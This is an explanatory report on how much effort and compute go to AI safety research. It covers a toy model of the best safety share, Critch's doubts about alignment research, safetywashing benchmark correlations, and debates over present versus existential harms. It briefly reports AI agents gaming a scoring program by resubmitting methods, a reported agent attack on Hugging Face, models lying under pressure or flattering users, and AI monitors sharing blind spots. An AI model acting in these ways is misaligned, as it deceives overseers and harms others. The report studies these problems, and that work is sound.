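Other proposals set a share of researchers or computing power rather than money. Critch and Hay's 20% target applied to researchers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes two proposals about compute, the processing power that AI companies use to train and run their systems. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems over four years. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, has since proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders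 can inspect.

A pledge of existing compute becomes a smaller share of a laboratory's total as that total grows. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so 20% of what it has today is 5% of what it will have in a year.

In a 2026 call, the New York State Assembly asked the leading laboratories to pace development together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" their race for capability, rather than to spend a set share of their budgets on safety. This is closer to what matters, since a third of the budget could still be too little. But nobody has a common unit for the two kinds of progress, so it would be hard to tell when the laboratories had met the condition.

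### How much goes to safety now

The available figures cover papers, staff, donations and compute, but not the share of any company's research budget spent on safety.

| Measure | Amount for safety | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at ten conferences, 2025 (Silva and Oduro) | 1,282 papers | 6.4% |
| Staff at four leading companies, 2026 (Glass.ai) | 373 people | About 3.4% |
| Technical safety researchers worldwide, 2025 | About 600 full-time | Unknown |
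| Donations to AI safety, 2024 | $110–130 million | Unknown |
| Anthropic's research compute, one week in July 2026 | Not published | About 6% |
| Anthropic's compute for research done by AI, same week | Not published | About 12% |

The staff figure comes from Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to say how many people they employed on safety, so Mint's columnist asked Glass.ai, a London research firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai counted temporary fellows as safety staff, and even participants in schemes that reward outsiders for reporting security flaws. Three of the companies said the estimate was too low but gave no figures of their own, and xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams' work. The total of more than 11,000 includes all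 the companies' employees, so safety staff presumably make up a larger share of the researchers.

The estimates of researchers and donations come from the Longterm Wiki, which compiles other people's figures, so they are best treated as rough. The donation figures exclude company and government spending, so they can't show whether anyone meets the one-third target.

The compute figures are Anthropic's own. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that the company counted compute as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally, so the 6% is a cautious estimate. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) also reports the company's warning that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. A theorist may need very little compute, while a single large experiment can use more than a university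 department does in a year.

### What a target assumes

A simple model can show what someone must believe for a target to be right. The formula below is an illustration, chosen because it is easy to solve, and no one has fitted it to data. Let *s* be the share of all machine-learning effort that goes to safety, and let the value of the whole effort be

*V* = *a* · ln(*s*) + *b* · ln(1 − *s*)

The logarithm (ln) represents diminishing returns. Each doubling of safety effort adds the same value, so going from 1% to 2% is worth as much as going from 10% to 20%. The numbers *a* and *b* measure the value of a proportional increase in safety work and in all other work, respectively.

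Moving a little effort to safety gains *a*/*s* per unit and costs *b*/(1 − *s*). The best share is where the two are equal:

*a*/*s* = *b*/(1 − *s*), so *s* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

One third is the best share only if *b* = 2*a*, which means that a 1% increase in other work is worth twice as much as a 1% increase in safety work. At any safety share *s*, moving a unit of effort from other work to safety gains (*a*/*b*) × (1 − *s*)/*s* times as much value as it loses. At 6.4% with *b* = 2*a*, this is 0.5 × 0.936/0.064, or about 7.3.

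| If the best share is | then *b* must be | and at 6.4% a small move gains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal to *a* | 14.6 times its cost |
| 33% | 2 times *a* | 7.3 times its cost |
| 20% | 4 times *a* | 3.7 times its cost |
| 6.4% | 14.6 times *a* | exactly its cost |

The sevenfold return follows from assuming that the one-third target is right, so it isn't evidence for the target. Someone who thinks the profession already has the right balance can choose *b* = 14.6*a* and find no gain. The model only makes people who disagree about the share state how much they think each kind of work is worth.

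The 6.4% is also too narrow a measure of what Bengio and colleagues want to fund, because they include work on bias, most of which Silva and Oduro count as ethics. Safety and ethics papers together made up about 12% of the conference papers in 2025. With *b* = 2*a*, the return at 12% is a little under four, and it would be lower if ordinary robustness research were included.

The model also assumes that total effort is fixed, that people are equally productive after they move, and that no project helps both sides. The logarithm makes a world without safety research infinitely bad, so the best share for safety is always above zero. The model also takes *b* to be positive, meaning that other research does good overall. If capabilities research did more harm than good, the best share would be 100%.

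If the best share of machine-learning effort to devote to safety is a third, then in the model, doubling the share from 6.4% to 12.8% brings 57% of the total gain, and reaching 20% brings 85%. People who disagree about whether the target should be 20% or 33% can still agree on raising the share to 20%.

### Who gives up the compute

In the simple model, "all other work" combines a company's capabilities research with serving its paying customers, and the company could take compute for safety from either. Gan works out which choice sacrifices less in a model where 50% of compute initially goes to capabilities research, 45% to serving customers and 5% to safety.

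The model covers the period from AI that can automate coding to AI that beats top human experts, which lasts 18 months if development runs at full speed. In the model, the risk that humans permanently lose control has two parts. One grows with each month that a capable system is in use, and the other grows with each gain in capability, however slowly it comes. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both parts, so knowledge gained early reduces the risk for more of the period.

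New capabilities arrive on the original dates if the compute comes from customers, but later if it comes from capabilities research. The delay leaves more time for safety knowledge to accumulate but also prolongs the risk at each level of capability. It can be short. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so moving five percentage points of compute from capabilities to safety doubles the safety compute and slows capabilities research by only about 5%, adding less than three weeks over the whole period.

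Whether extra safety work should take compute from customers or from capabilities research depends partly on what happens once the most capable system is finished. If customers can immediately use all the compute that research no longer needs, they lose a lot from delay, and Gan finds that the compute for safety should usually come from them. If much of that compute is unsuitable for serving customers, capabilities research should contribute too. But one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts put at least 73% of its compute spending outside paying customers. With so much going to research, Gan finds that taking compute from capabilities sacrifices less in either case.

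In the main scenario, customers give up about two of the 18 months' worth of services, and most of the safety spending comes early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. These results depend on assumptions about the risks and how much safety research achieves, so they don't show that real safety research would work that well.

### Whether more people would help

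Extra effort may be less productive than these models assume, for example if there aren't enough experienced people to train newcomers. According to the Longterm Wiki, the number of technical safety researchers has grown by about 21% a year. At that rate, a field of 600 people would take about 24 years to reach 55,000, a third of the UCL list.

The field may be able to grow faster than it has so far. Most recent safety papers have no visible link to the established safety organisations. Many people evidently start without a mentor from that community, though the paper counts don't measure the quality of their work. The rise in applications to MATS suggests that many more people want a mentor.

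In the simple model, if newcomers achieve half as much as existing safety researchers and *b* = 2*a*, the gain from moving the first of them is still 3.7 times the loss, and the best share falls only from 33% to 29%. If they achieve a quarter as much, it falls to about 21%. Moving any of them would be a mistake only if they were less than about a seventh as productive.

But this leaves out the mentors' time. A student who does a fifth of a researcher's work and takes up a quarter of a mentor's week at first reduces the total amount of work done. Training the student then helps only if the danger is far enough away for the student's later work to make up for that loss.

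Whether machine-learning skills transfer to safety research depends on the topic. Someone who has trained image classifiers can probably learn to test language models for dangerous abilities, because both involve running experiments on neural networks. Agent foundations requires a kind of mathematics that few machine-learning researchers know, so moving many of them to safety would probably increase the work on topics that are already popular.

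Relabelling is a more serious problem for targets than for the arguments behind them. A company that must spend a third of its budget on safety can count its reliability team towards the target by renaming it, which makes it harder to find out whether anyone has moved to safety work. But if half the papers now counted as safety were only relabelled, the case for moving people would be stronger, because the true share would be 3.2% and the return in the simple model would double to about 15.

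Outsiders could check some of this. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a system or running one, but that it is harder to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the independent evaluators it plans to host will monitor key figures such as its own. The evaluators could at least question how the company classifies a project.

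Others object that the dangers are too distant or vague to study. Critch heard a similar objection to alignment research after a 2011 presentation by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng led him to conclude that deep learning would probably take off and create a need for such research. Ng didn't share that concern, and others told Critch it was too soon. In 2020, Critch thought alignment researchers were making the same mistake about how society would manage many AI systems at once.

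One correct prediction doesn't show that early work would have been useful. Amodei's comparison with learning psychology from bacteria is a reasonable reply, because people who start too soon may study the wrong thing. The objection that the risks are distant has become much weaker since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The objection about vagueness is still a good one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain that researchers can't safely test a powerful system by deploying it where it could do serious harm. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker systems, and then judge how well the results reflect the real danger. Doubling the number of experiments on a poor substitute may teach them very little. A few people developing better substitutes could be more useful than many new researchers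 working with the existing ones.

### Replacing researchers' hours with compute

If AI systems can do safety research themselves, a company could expand it without hiring anyone. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether they can on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of users and help with harmful requests.

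For each problem, five AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it. After a monitor checked the code, the agent trained a small language model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again.

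A method's score was how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If a model started at 60% on an honesty test and reached 80%, the method had closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined several tests for each problem using a geometric mean, so a method that failed completely on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

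The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents found a better method on all seven problems the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day, although this excludes the cost of chips for training and testing.

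Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one, and the comparison gave the agents an advantage. They could see their scores and try again, while the people each submitted one idea without testing it. Each winning method was also the best of about 150, so some probably scored well partly by luck.

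Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so experienced people may add little to the search for a method once a good test exists. However, the participants may not have been the strongest researchers in the field.

The agents also did well on a more realistic task. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, had closed 72%.

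All of this work concerned failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues chose such problems partly because automating research is safer when a fixed test defines success. They also found the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

Bowkis and colleagues worry about the part of alignment research that has no such test, which is deciding whether all the evidence together shows that the next system is safe to deploy. AI systems learn to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice. Systems with the same training may also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three safety checks misses a dangerous system 10% of the time. All three will miss it once in a thousand cases if they fail independently, but once in ten if they fail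 in the same cases.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that safety problems, unlike capabilities, can't be solved just by using more compute to train bigger models. Chen and colleagues' agents instead use compute to do the research itself. Where a reliable test exists, a company that wants more safety research should now probably move compute before it moves people. Anthropic's figures may already reflect this, since safety's share of compute was twice as high in the research done by AI.

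People are still needed to design the tests, decide what the results mean and check the agents' work, and checking can cost more than the research. Spending an hour reviewing each of the 150 or so methods for one problem would cost about $22,500 at the researchers' rate, more than twenty times the cost of running the five agents. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors for most of this checking, which is affordable but brings back the danger that the monitors share the agents' blind spots.

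## Whether safety research lowers the risk or speeds up AI

The case for moving people or compute to safety depends on safety research making a disaster less likely. Critch doubts that alignment research does this. In his 2020 overview, he called contributions to alignment "generally unhelpful to existential safety", apart from what researchers learn by making them.

### Less time to agree on rules

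Critch's first argument is that alignment research can raise the risk of extinction even when it works as intended. Few people want to pay for an AI system that ignores what they ask. Alignment research makes systems do what users want, so companies can sell powerful systems sooner. Governments then have less time to negotiate treaties on how people may use these systems, which raises that risk if humanity needs such treaties to survive.

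The argument depends on what governments would do with the extra time. Suppose they would agree on limits for some dangerous kind of system by 2032, and companies would release the first one in 2033. Research that brought the release forward to 2031 would leave a year without rules. If governments wouldn't agree until 2045, losing those two years would matter much less.

In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger describes a related problem that he calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes more useful, but it still makes mistakes and nobody knows how it works. Companies then have a huge incentive to deploy it even though they can't trust it. Partial progress could therefore increase the danger, even if further progress would reduce it again.

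Krueger imagines a system that would earn its developer $1 billion but have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The developer's own risk of dying would be one that people accept for much less money, but the expected number of deaths worldwide would be about 8,000. He said he wouldn't deploy such a system, but that if systems like it existed, everyone would probably die very quickly.

### Obedient systems and shared losses

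Critch's second argument is that AI systems that each serve their owners well could together destroy something all people need, much as cars together pollute the air. This argument would hold even if alignment research didn't speed up AI.

Suppose fifty fishing companies each have an AI system that finds fish, sends out boats and looks for gaps in the regulations. Every system does what its owner wants, and the fish die out. More obedient systems would only make the fish die out sooner. The same process would threaten human survival only if it depleted something people can't replace, such as breathable air.

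Critch expects this kind of harm to be harder to prevent than an accident. If a company's robot breaks a stranger's window, a court can make the company pay. Courts are much less effective when many interacting systems cause the harm and no single party is responsible. Interacting systems also have to keep track of one another, which leaves them less capacity to account for bystanders.

Krueger makes a similar point by asking what would happen if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow. Many people would probably start exploiting flaws in laws and customs that nobody is clever enough to exploit now. If Sam Altman alone woke up smarter, the problem would be how much power he had. Aligning AI with its users risks something like the first outcome, and aligning it with its developers risks the second. Krueger acknowledges that society might adapt if the change were smooth enough.

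The fishing companies don't want the fish to die out either, so they could use the same AI systems to negotiate catch limits and check that everyone keeps to them, much as Paul Christiano suggested in his comments on Critch's post. The second argument is about whether they would do so in time.

### What the dispute turns on

Christiano mainly replied that companies may use better reliability to sell a better product instead of selling sooner, and that alignment directly reduces the risk of AI systems competently doing things nobody wants. The commenter Nisan put the condition for Critch's argument most clearly. Critch is right only if every AI product that passes its maker's internal review and avoids immediate lawsuits, as a commercial product must, is also aligned well enough not to end the world. Companies would then do all the necessary research anyway, and outside help would mostly save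 them time. Nisan doubted that alignment was so easy.

Daniel Filan thought Critch had overlooked the most obvious benefit of alignment, which is that it would let people build the powerful AI they want without losing control of it. He thought anyone who accepts Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments that such systems are hard to align should consider alignment necessary for existential safety, though not sufficient.

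On the second argument, Christiano expected existing institutions to cope by using aligned AI themselves. He added that systems representing individual people could take part in markets and democracies. Vanessa Kosoy answered that this is harder than it sounds. With only a few AI systems, anyone who hijacks how people give them instructions gains enormous power. If everybody has one, each must be cheap, and simple enough to use without training, and the systems must be good at cooperating.

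Some of the areas Critch prefers may also need alignment. Nisan gave the example of an AI system that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third. The system would have to understand what all three want. Another commenter, William_S, expected fairness research to need preference learning, but thought it plausible that companies would make the necessary progress without help.

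The reviewer Raemon traced much of the disagreement to different expectations about how advanced AI will arrive. People close to MIRI tend to expect the first team with a very capable system to gain an overwhelming advantage, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether that system is aligned. Critch expects companies to release many less powerful systems that become dangerous as they interact.

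The dispute over timing comes down to three quantities. In a simplified form, alignment research lowers the overall risk if

*m* > *t* × *g*

where *m* is the number of percentage points by which it lowers the risk from misaligned systems, *t* is the number of months by which it brings powerful systems forward, and *g* is the number of points by which society would have lowered the risk in each of those months. Suppose the research costs six months and society would have removed 0.2 points a month. The research then has to lower the risk from misalignment by more than 1.2 points. Christiano expects *m* to be large, while Critch expects it to be small because companies will do much of the work anyway. Neither of them estimated *t* or *g*.

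Critch concluded only that robustness research contributed little of direct value to humanity's long-term fate. He told Christiano that he wasn't asking anyone to fear the research on the grounds that it might bring powerful AI sooner.

### The test case of human feedback

The best-known example of safety research that became a product is learning from human feedback. People compare two of a system's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the system to produce answers that this model rates highly. The 2017 paper by Christiano and others that Critch cited was partly research on how to make AI systems pursue goals that are hard to specify.

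In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, after training it in a similar way.

People who share Critch's view see this history as what he predicted. A method for making AI do what people want also made AI much easier to sell. In 2024 Critch wrote that AI companies use such advances almost immediately, both in their products and in the tools that help their staff build the next system. The second use may matter more, because it speeds up research as well as sales.

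Someone closer to Christiano's view can reply that companies would have sold chatbots anyway, but with less control over what the chatbots did. Critch himself was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public understand how far AI had advanced. Safety's share of conference papers more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, as the field moved to large language models. Chatbots may have shortened the time available for safety research, but they also seem to have persuaded more researchers to work on it.

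*The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in The Gradient, argues that the need to build products complicates companies' efforts to understand alignment and makes it doubtful that their methods are suited to averting catastrophe. If so, one of these methods could have sped up AI without doing much for existential safety.

Settling the question would require knowing what would have happened without the 2017 paper, which nobody can observe. Other researchers might have published the same idea a few months later. Developers might also have made a chatbot that was almost as popular by training a model on example answers written by people instead. The delay could therefore have been a few weeks or a few years.

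Even a known delay wouldn't settle whether the method did harm. If chatbots had arrived later, companies might have had far more computing power by then, and progress could have been more sudden. Critch mentions this as a reason faster progress is sometimes safer. Krueger thinks a different sudden jump would be much larger. People in an organisation now take weeks to discuss results and decide what to do next, while an AI system could decide in milliseconds. A company that removes people from these decisions would speed up enormously, even if its computing power had grown gradually.

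### Safety gains relative to capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a standard that can be applied to individual projects without knowing how AI would otherwise have developed. They want researchers to improve safety relative to general capabilities, so that AI systems become safer than ordinary progress would have made them. Authors who fill out the x-risk sheet argue in words that their work does this, but the improvement can also be measured.

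Suppose models that score 60 on tests of general ability usually score 50 on a safety test, and models that score 70 usually score 58. A method that raises a model's ability from 60 to 70 and its safety score from 50 to 58 has made no safety gain by this standard, because models of that ability usually score 58 anyway. A method that leaves ability at 60 and raises the safety score from 50 to 55 has gained five points.

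The standard addresses only part of Critch's objection. It identifies research that makes systems more capable, but the five-point gain could still lead the company to release its system sooner if poor safety was its only reason for waiting.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to the benchmarks researchers use to measure safety. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress in safety. Mazeika co-wrote the paper, and Hendrycks contributed the idea for it.

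They first measured general capability. For 26 chat models, they collected scores on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then calculated the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most:

capability of model *i* = *w*₁*B*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*B*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*B*ᵢ₁₂

Here *B*ᵢ₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first test and *w*₁ is that test's weight. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' scores.

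Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, where a higher score means a safer model. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The team counted correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
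|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would like in conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other chatbots | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
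| GCG | Resists an automated attack on its safeguards | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked the models' capability. A company could raise its scores on these just by training a larger model, and then advertise the result as progress in safety. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks at the bottom of the table. They flattered users more and contained more information that could help someone build a weapon.

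The results don't seem to favour the team's own earlier work. ETHICS did badly, although Hendrycks led its development and Critch was a co-author. A model can know what people consider wrong and do it anyway, so testing its moral knowledge is different from testing its moral behaviour.

### When a safety score hides capability

Calibration is the clearest illustration of how a safety score can mislead. A well-calibrated model that claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which penalises the difference between the stated probability and what turns out to be true. In a simplified case where a model always states the same confidence *c* and is right with frequency *p*, the score is

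(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term measures calibration, and the second mostly measures how often the model is wrong. A model that claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that claims 90% and is right 95% of the time is less well calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of 0.0025 + 0.0475 = 0.05. Across the chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with a good Brier score, but only 0.20 with calibration alone.

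They also found that calibration error rose by 11.5% on average in models trained for chat. Training a model to give answers people like can therefore make its confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is right, though chat training includes more than human feedback.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by testing a safety method on one model and checking that the model's general ability hasn't changed. Ren and colleagues reply that such practices don't last. For example, one test of social bias included easy questions only for comparison, and scores on those questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Google DeepMind still reported those scores as a safety result for its Gemma models.

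A benchmark's correlation with capability doesn't show that the research using it is capabilities research. GPQA, for example, was designed to provide hard questions for experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. A more capable model will answer more of the questions, but the experiments are about the people supervising it. Ren and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they call many scalable oversight methods repackaged capability research.

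The numbers are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8, and a measured 0.33 with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6. The extremes of the table are therefore much more reliable than the middle. The study leaves out interpretability, the largest topic in published safety research, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

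A high correlation can be good news if the benchmark measures something that matters, because the problem will then shrink as models improve. The paper usefully recommends that safety researchers work on something else in such cases.

Later work has followed some of this advice. In 2025 Ren, Mazeika, Hendrycks and others published *The MASK Benchmark*, which tests whether models say things they don't appear to believe when pressured to lie. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The correlations date from 2024 and may have changed since. Ren and colleagues suspected that one older test, a set of language puzzles chosen to fool earlier models, had once measured something distinct from capability.

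### Who uses the result

In 2024 Critch argued that no technical advance is safe in itself. An obedient AI system can help its user build a dangerous one. Tools for seeing how a model works help developers improve it faster, and a truthful system will answer questions from someone whose project threatens everybody. He therefore wants researchers to have a social model, an account of who will receive their results and what those people will do with them.

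Critch also rejected a single scale running from safety to capabilities. He thinks alignment research almost always brings powerful AI sooner, but that an earlier arrival isn't always worse. A project could therefore do very well by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard and still increase the danger.

Safety engineers reached a similar conclusion about other technologies long ago. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, to AI. It treats safety as a property of technology, people and institutions together, so changing a model or algorithm isn't enough to ensure it. Designers also have to examine where people will use the system, whom it affects, and which formal and informal rules govern it.

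The best reply to Critch came from a reader who thought his conclusion depended on which of two dangers was larger. Suppose AI is much more likely to destroy the world because nobody can specify its goals properly than because it obeys the wrong people. Research on making AI obedient would then help on average, and researchers could do it without studying how each result will be used, even if it brought powerful AI somewhat sooner. Another reader added that hardly any human misuse could be worse than a superintelligence entirely out of control, though he expected most futures with controllable AI to go very badly too.

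This reply relies on a very simple social model of its own, in which people with obedient AI are less dangerous than AI that obeys nobody. Critch is right that researchers can't avoid some such assumption. But a rough assumption may be enough for a decision as general as whether to work on alignment at all, just as an engineer can often ignore small variations in gravity.

To decide what to do with a particular result, researchers need to know who would receive it and how they would use it. For example, a group might find a cheap way to remove the safeguards from a publicly available model. If the group publishes a warning, lawmakers and other developers learn that the safeguards are weak, but if it gives the method only to a company that wants to bypass the safeguards, the research makes misuse easier.

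## Whether concern about extinction displaces concern about present harm

Safety research may lower the risk of extinction and still leave people whom AI systems already harm worse off. Critics argue that attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, and that talk of extinction draws them away from discrimination, surveillance and job losses.

The complaint is older than the public warnings of 2023. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, experts called stories about superintelligence important but possibly distracting. One said that Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had written "wonderful stories" about it, and that this made the subject easy to talk about but did not make it the greatest risk. A year later, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses, the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday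 when AI poses risks today".

### What the critics argue

The simplest version of the charge is that warnings about extinction can make people forget warnings about present harm. A minister who hears ten warnings about AI may remember only three, one of which will be about human extinction, and forget the one about a biased model denying people their benefits.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use newspaper articles and blog posts to reconstruct a more elaborate version of the argument that concern about extinction displaces concern about present harm. In this version, talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, and technology executives come to dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves. It also holds that companies keep the discussion on the future and that politicians legislate for AI that doesn't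 exist yet.

Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. More investment could also fund work on both present harm and extinction risk. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Their point about ChatGPT is still a good one, but it doesn't address the simpler complaint about the minister.

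In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp make the best case that the conflict is about more than limited attention. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions.

Suppose a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million then saves a million lives in expectation. By this calculation, a project that is certain to stop an agency from wrongly refusing benefits to 100,000 people is worth far less. Müller and Spielkamp object that the probability is a guess presented as a measurement, and that rights aren't quantities that a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh. They conclude that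 people who calculate like this can't treat present harms as comparably important, so the two sides can't have a real dialogue.

Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that such calculations favour dangers with a short, simple chain of causes. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate, which could leave them helpless against an existential threat. They think that this is about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, but that longtermists give it far less attention. They accept that showing this bias would require empirical research.

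Their evidence on influence is more concrete. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had directed to AI safety. In 2022, one of its fellowships placed a technology adviser with US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the funder had access to lawmakers, but not that Heinrich neglected anything as a result.

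The argument against longtermism doesn't apply to everyone who worries about extinction. A researcher who thinks AI could kill everybody now alive within twenty years can consider that urgent without giving any weight to future people. She may also think that people have a right not to be killed by somebody else's experiment.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a more radical charge. According to Silva and Oduro's summary of their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace much of the safety movement to a bundle of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies adopted the eugenicists' conception of intelligence, and that their followers promise a paradise built by superintelligence while warning of an apocalypse if it goes wrong. If they are right, the movement neglects racism because of what its members have valued from the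 start, not because they lack time.

An AI system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous even if the first people to worry about it had held repugnant views. But people's values can affect which harms they think are worth measuring, and researchers can check for this effect.

### Whose harm counts

Silva and Oduro used their collection of conference papers to check whether concern about extinction displaces concern about present harm. They started from the work of Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white, well-off man as if he were humanity itself. They therefore expected safety researchers to treat harm to Black people as "bias", a matter outside their subject, and to reserve "catastrophe" for harms that would reach everyone. They specified which results would contradict this expectation.

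The table gives their main comparisons, as shares of the papers in each field.

| What the abstract shows | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions AI harming people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Names Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |
| Relies on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Uses data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Uses evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
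| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Part of the result follows from the definitions. Because Silva and Oduro usually count work on social bias in chatbots as ethics, a paper on how a chatbot stereotypes Black women wouldn't normally raise the figures for safety. They admit it is "partly true by construction" that race research is classified as ethics. They chose the narrow definition of safety because companies use it to decide which risks require action.

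The 11% may also be an undercount, because the coding rules don't treat a mention of catastrophic risk alone as a mention of harm to people. An abstract about preventing human extinction could therefore be coded as mentioning no harm to anyone. Most safety papers discuss models without discussing the people who use them, but the figure can't show that their authors don't care about people.

Silva and Oduro offer three measures that they consider independent of how they labelled the papers. One is how often safety papers mention race. Only eight of the 2,182 do, and six of those mention it only as an attribute in a dataset. But this measure isn't really independent, because the rule on social bias had already moved most of the papers likely to mention race into ethics.

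Their measure of vocabulary is better because it covers papers in both fields. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in safety terms. But the language model that made these judgements had the definitions of both fields in its instructions, which may have influenced its judgements.

Publication venue is the most independent measure, since moving the border between safety and ethics would not change it. The three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254 papers, or 55%, although they account for 2.5% of all papers in the collection. The four large machine-learning conferences, which account for 76.5% of all papers, published 30.

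Some of the race-focused papers show that safety methods, including toxic-language filters and alignment training, can harm speakers of African American English. For example, a filter may remove a harmless sentence because of the writer's dialect. Any user would want that fixed, and safety researchers built the filter, yet the researchers who studied these faults published their findings as ethics rather than safety.

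The results are good evidence that safety researchers rarely work on racial harm, but much weaker evidence that safety research has displaced such work. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, or from 0.24% to 0.34% of all accepted papers. Ethics researchers don't often name Black communities either.

### Does reading about extinction change what people worry about?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes members of the public less worried about present harm. It used three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

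Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

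The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group. If reading about existential risk distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms would be negative.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change |
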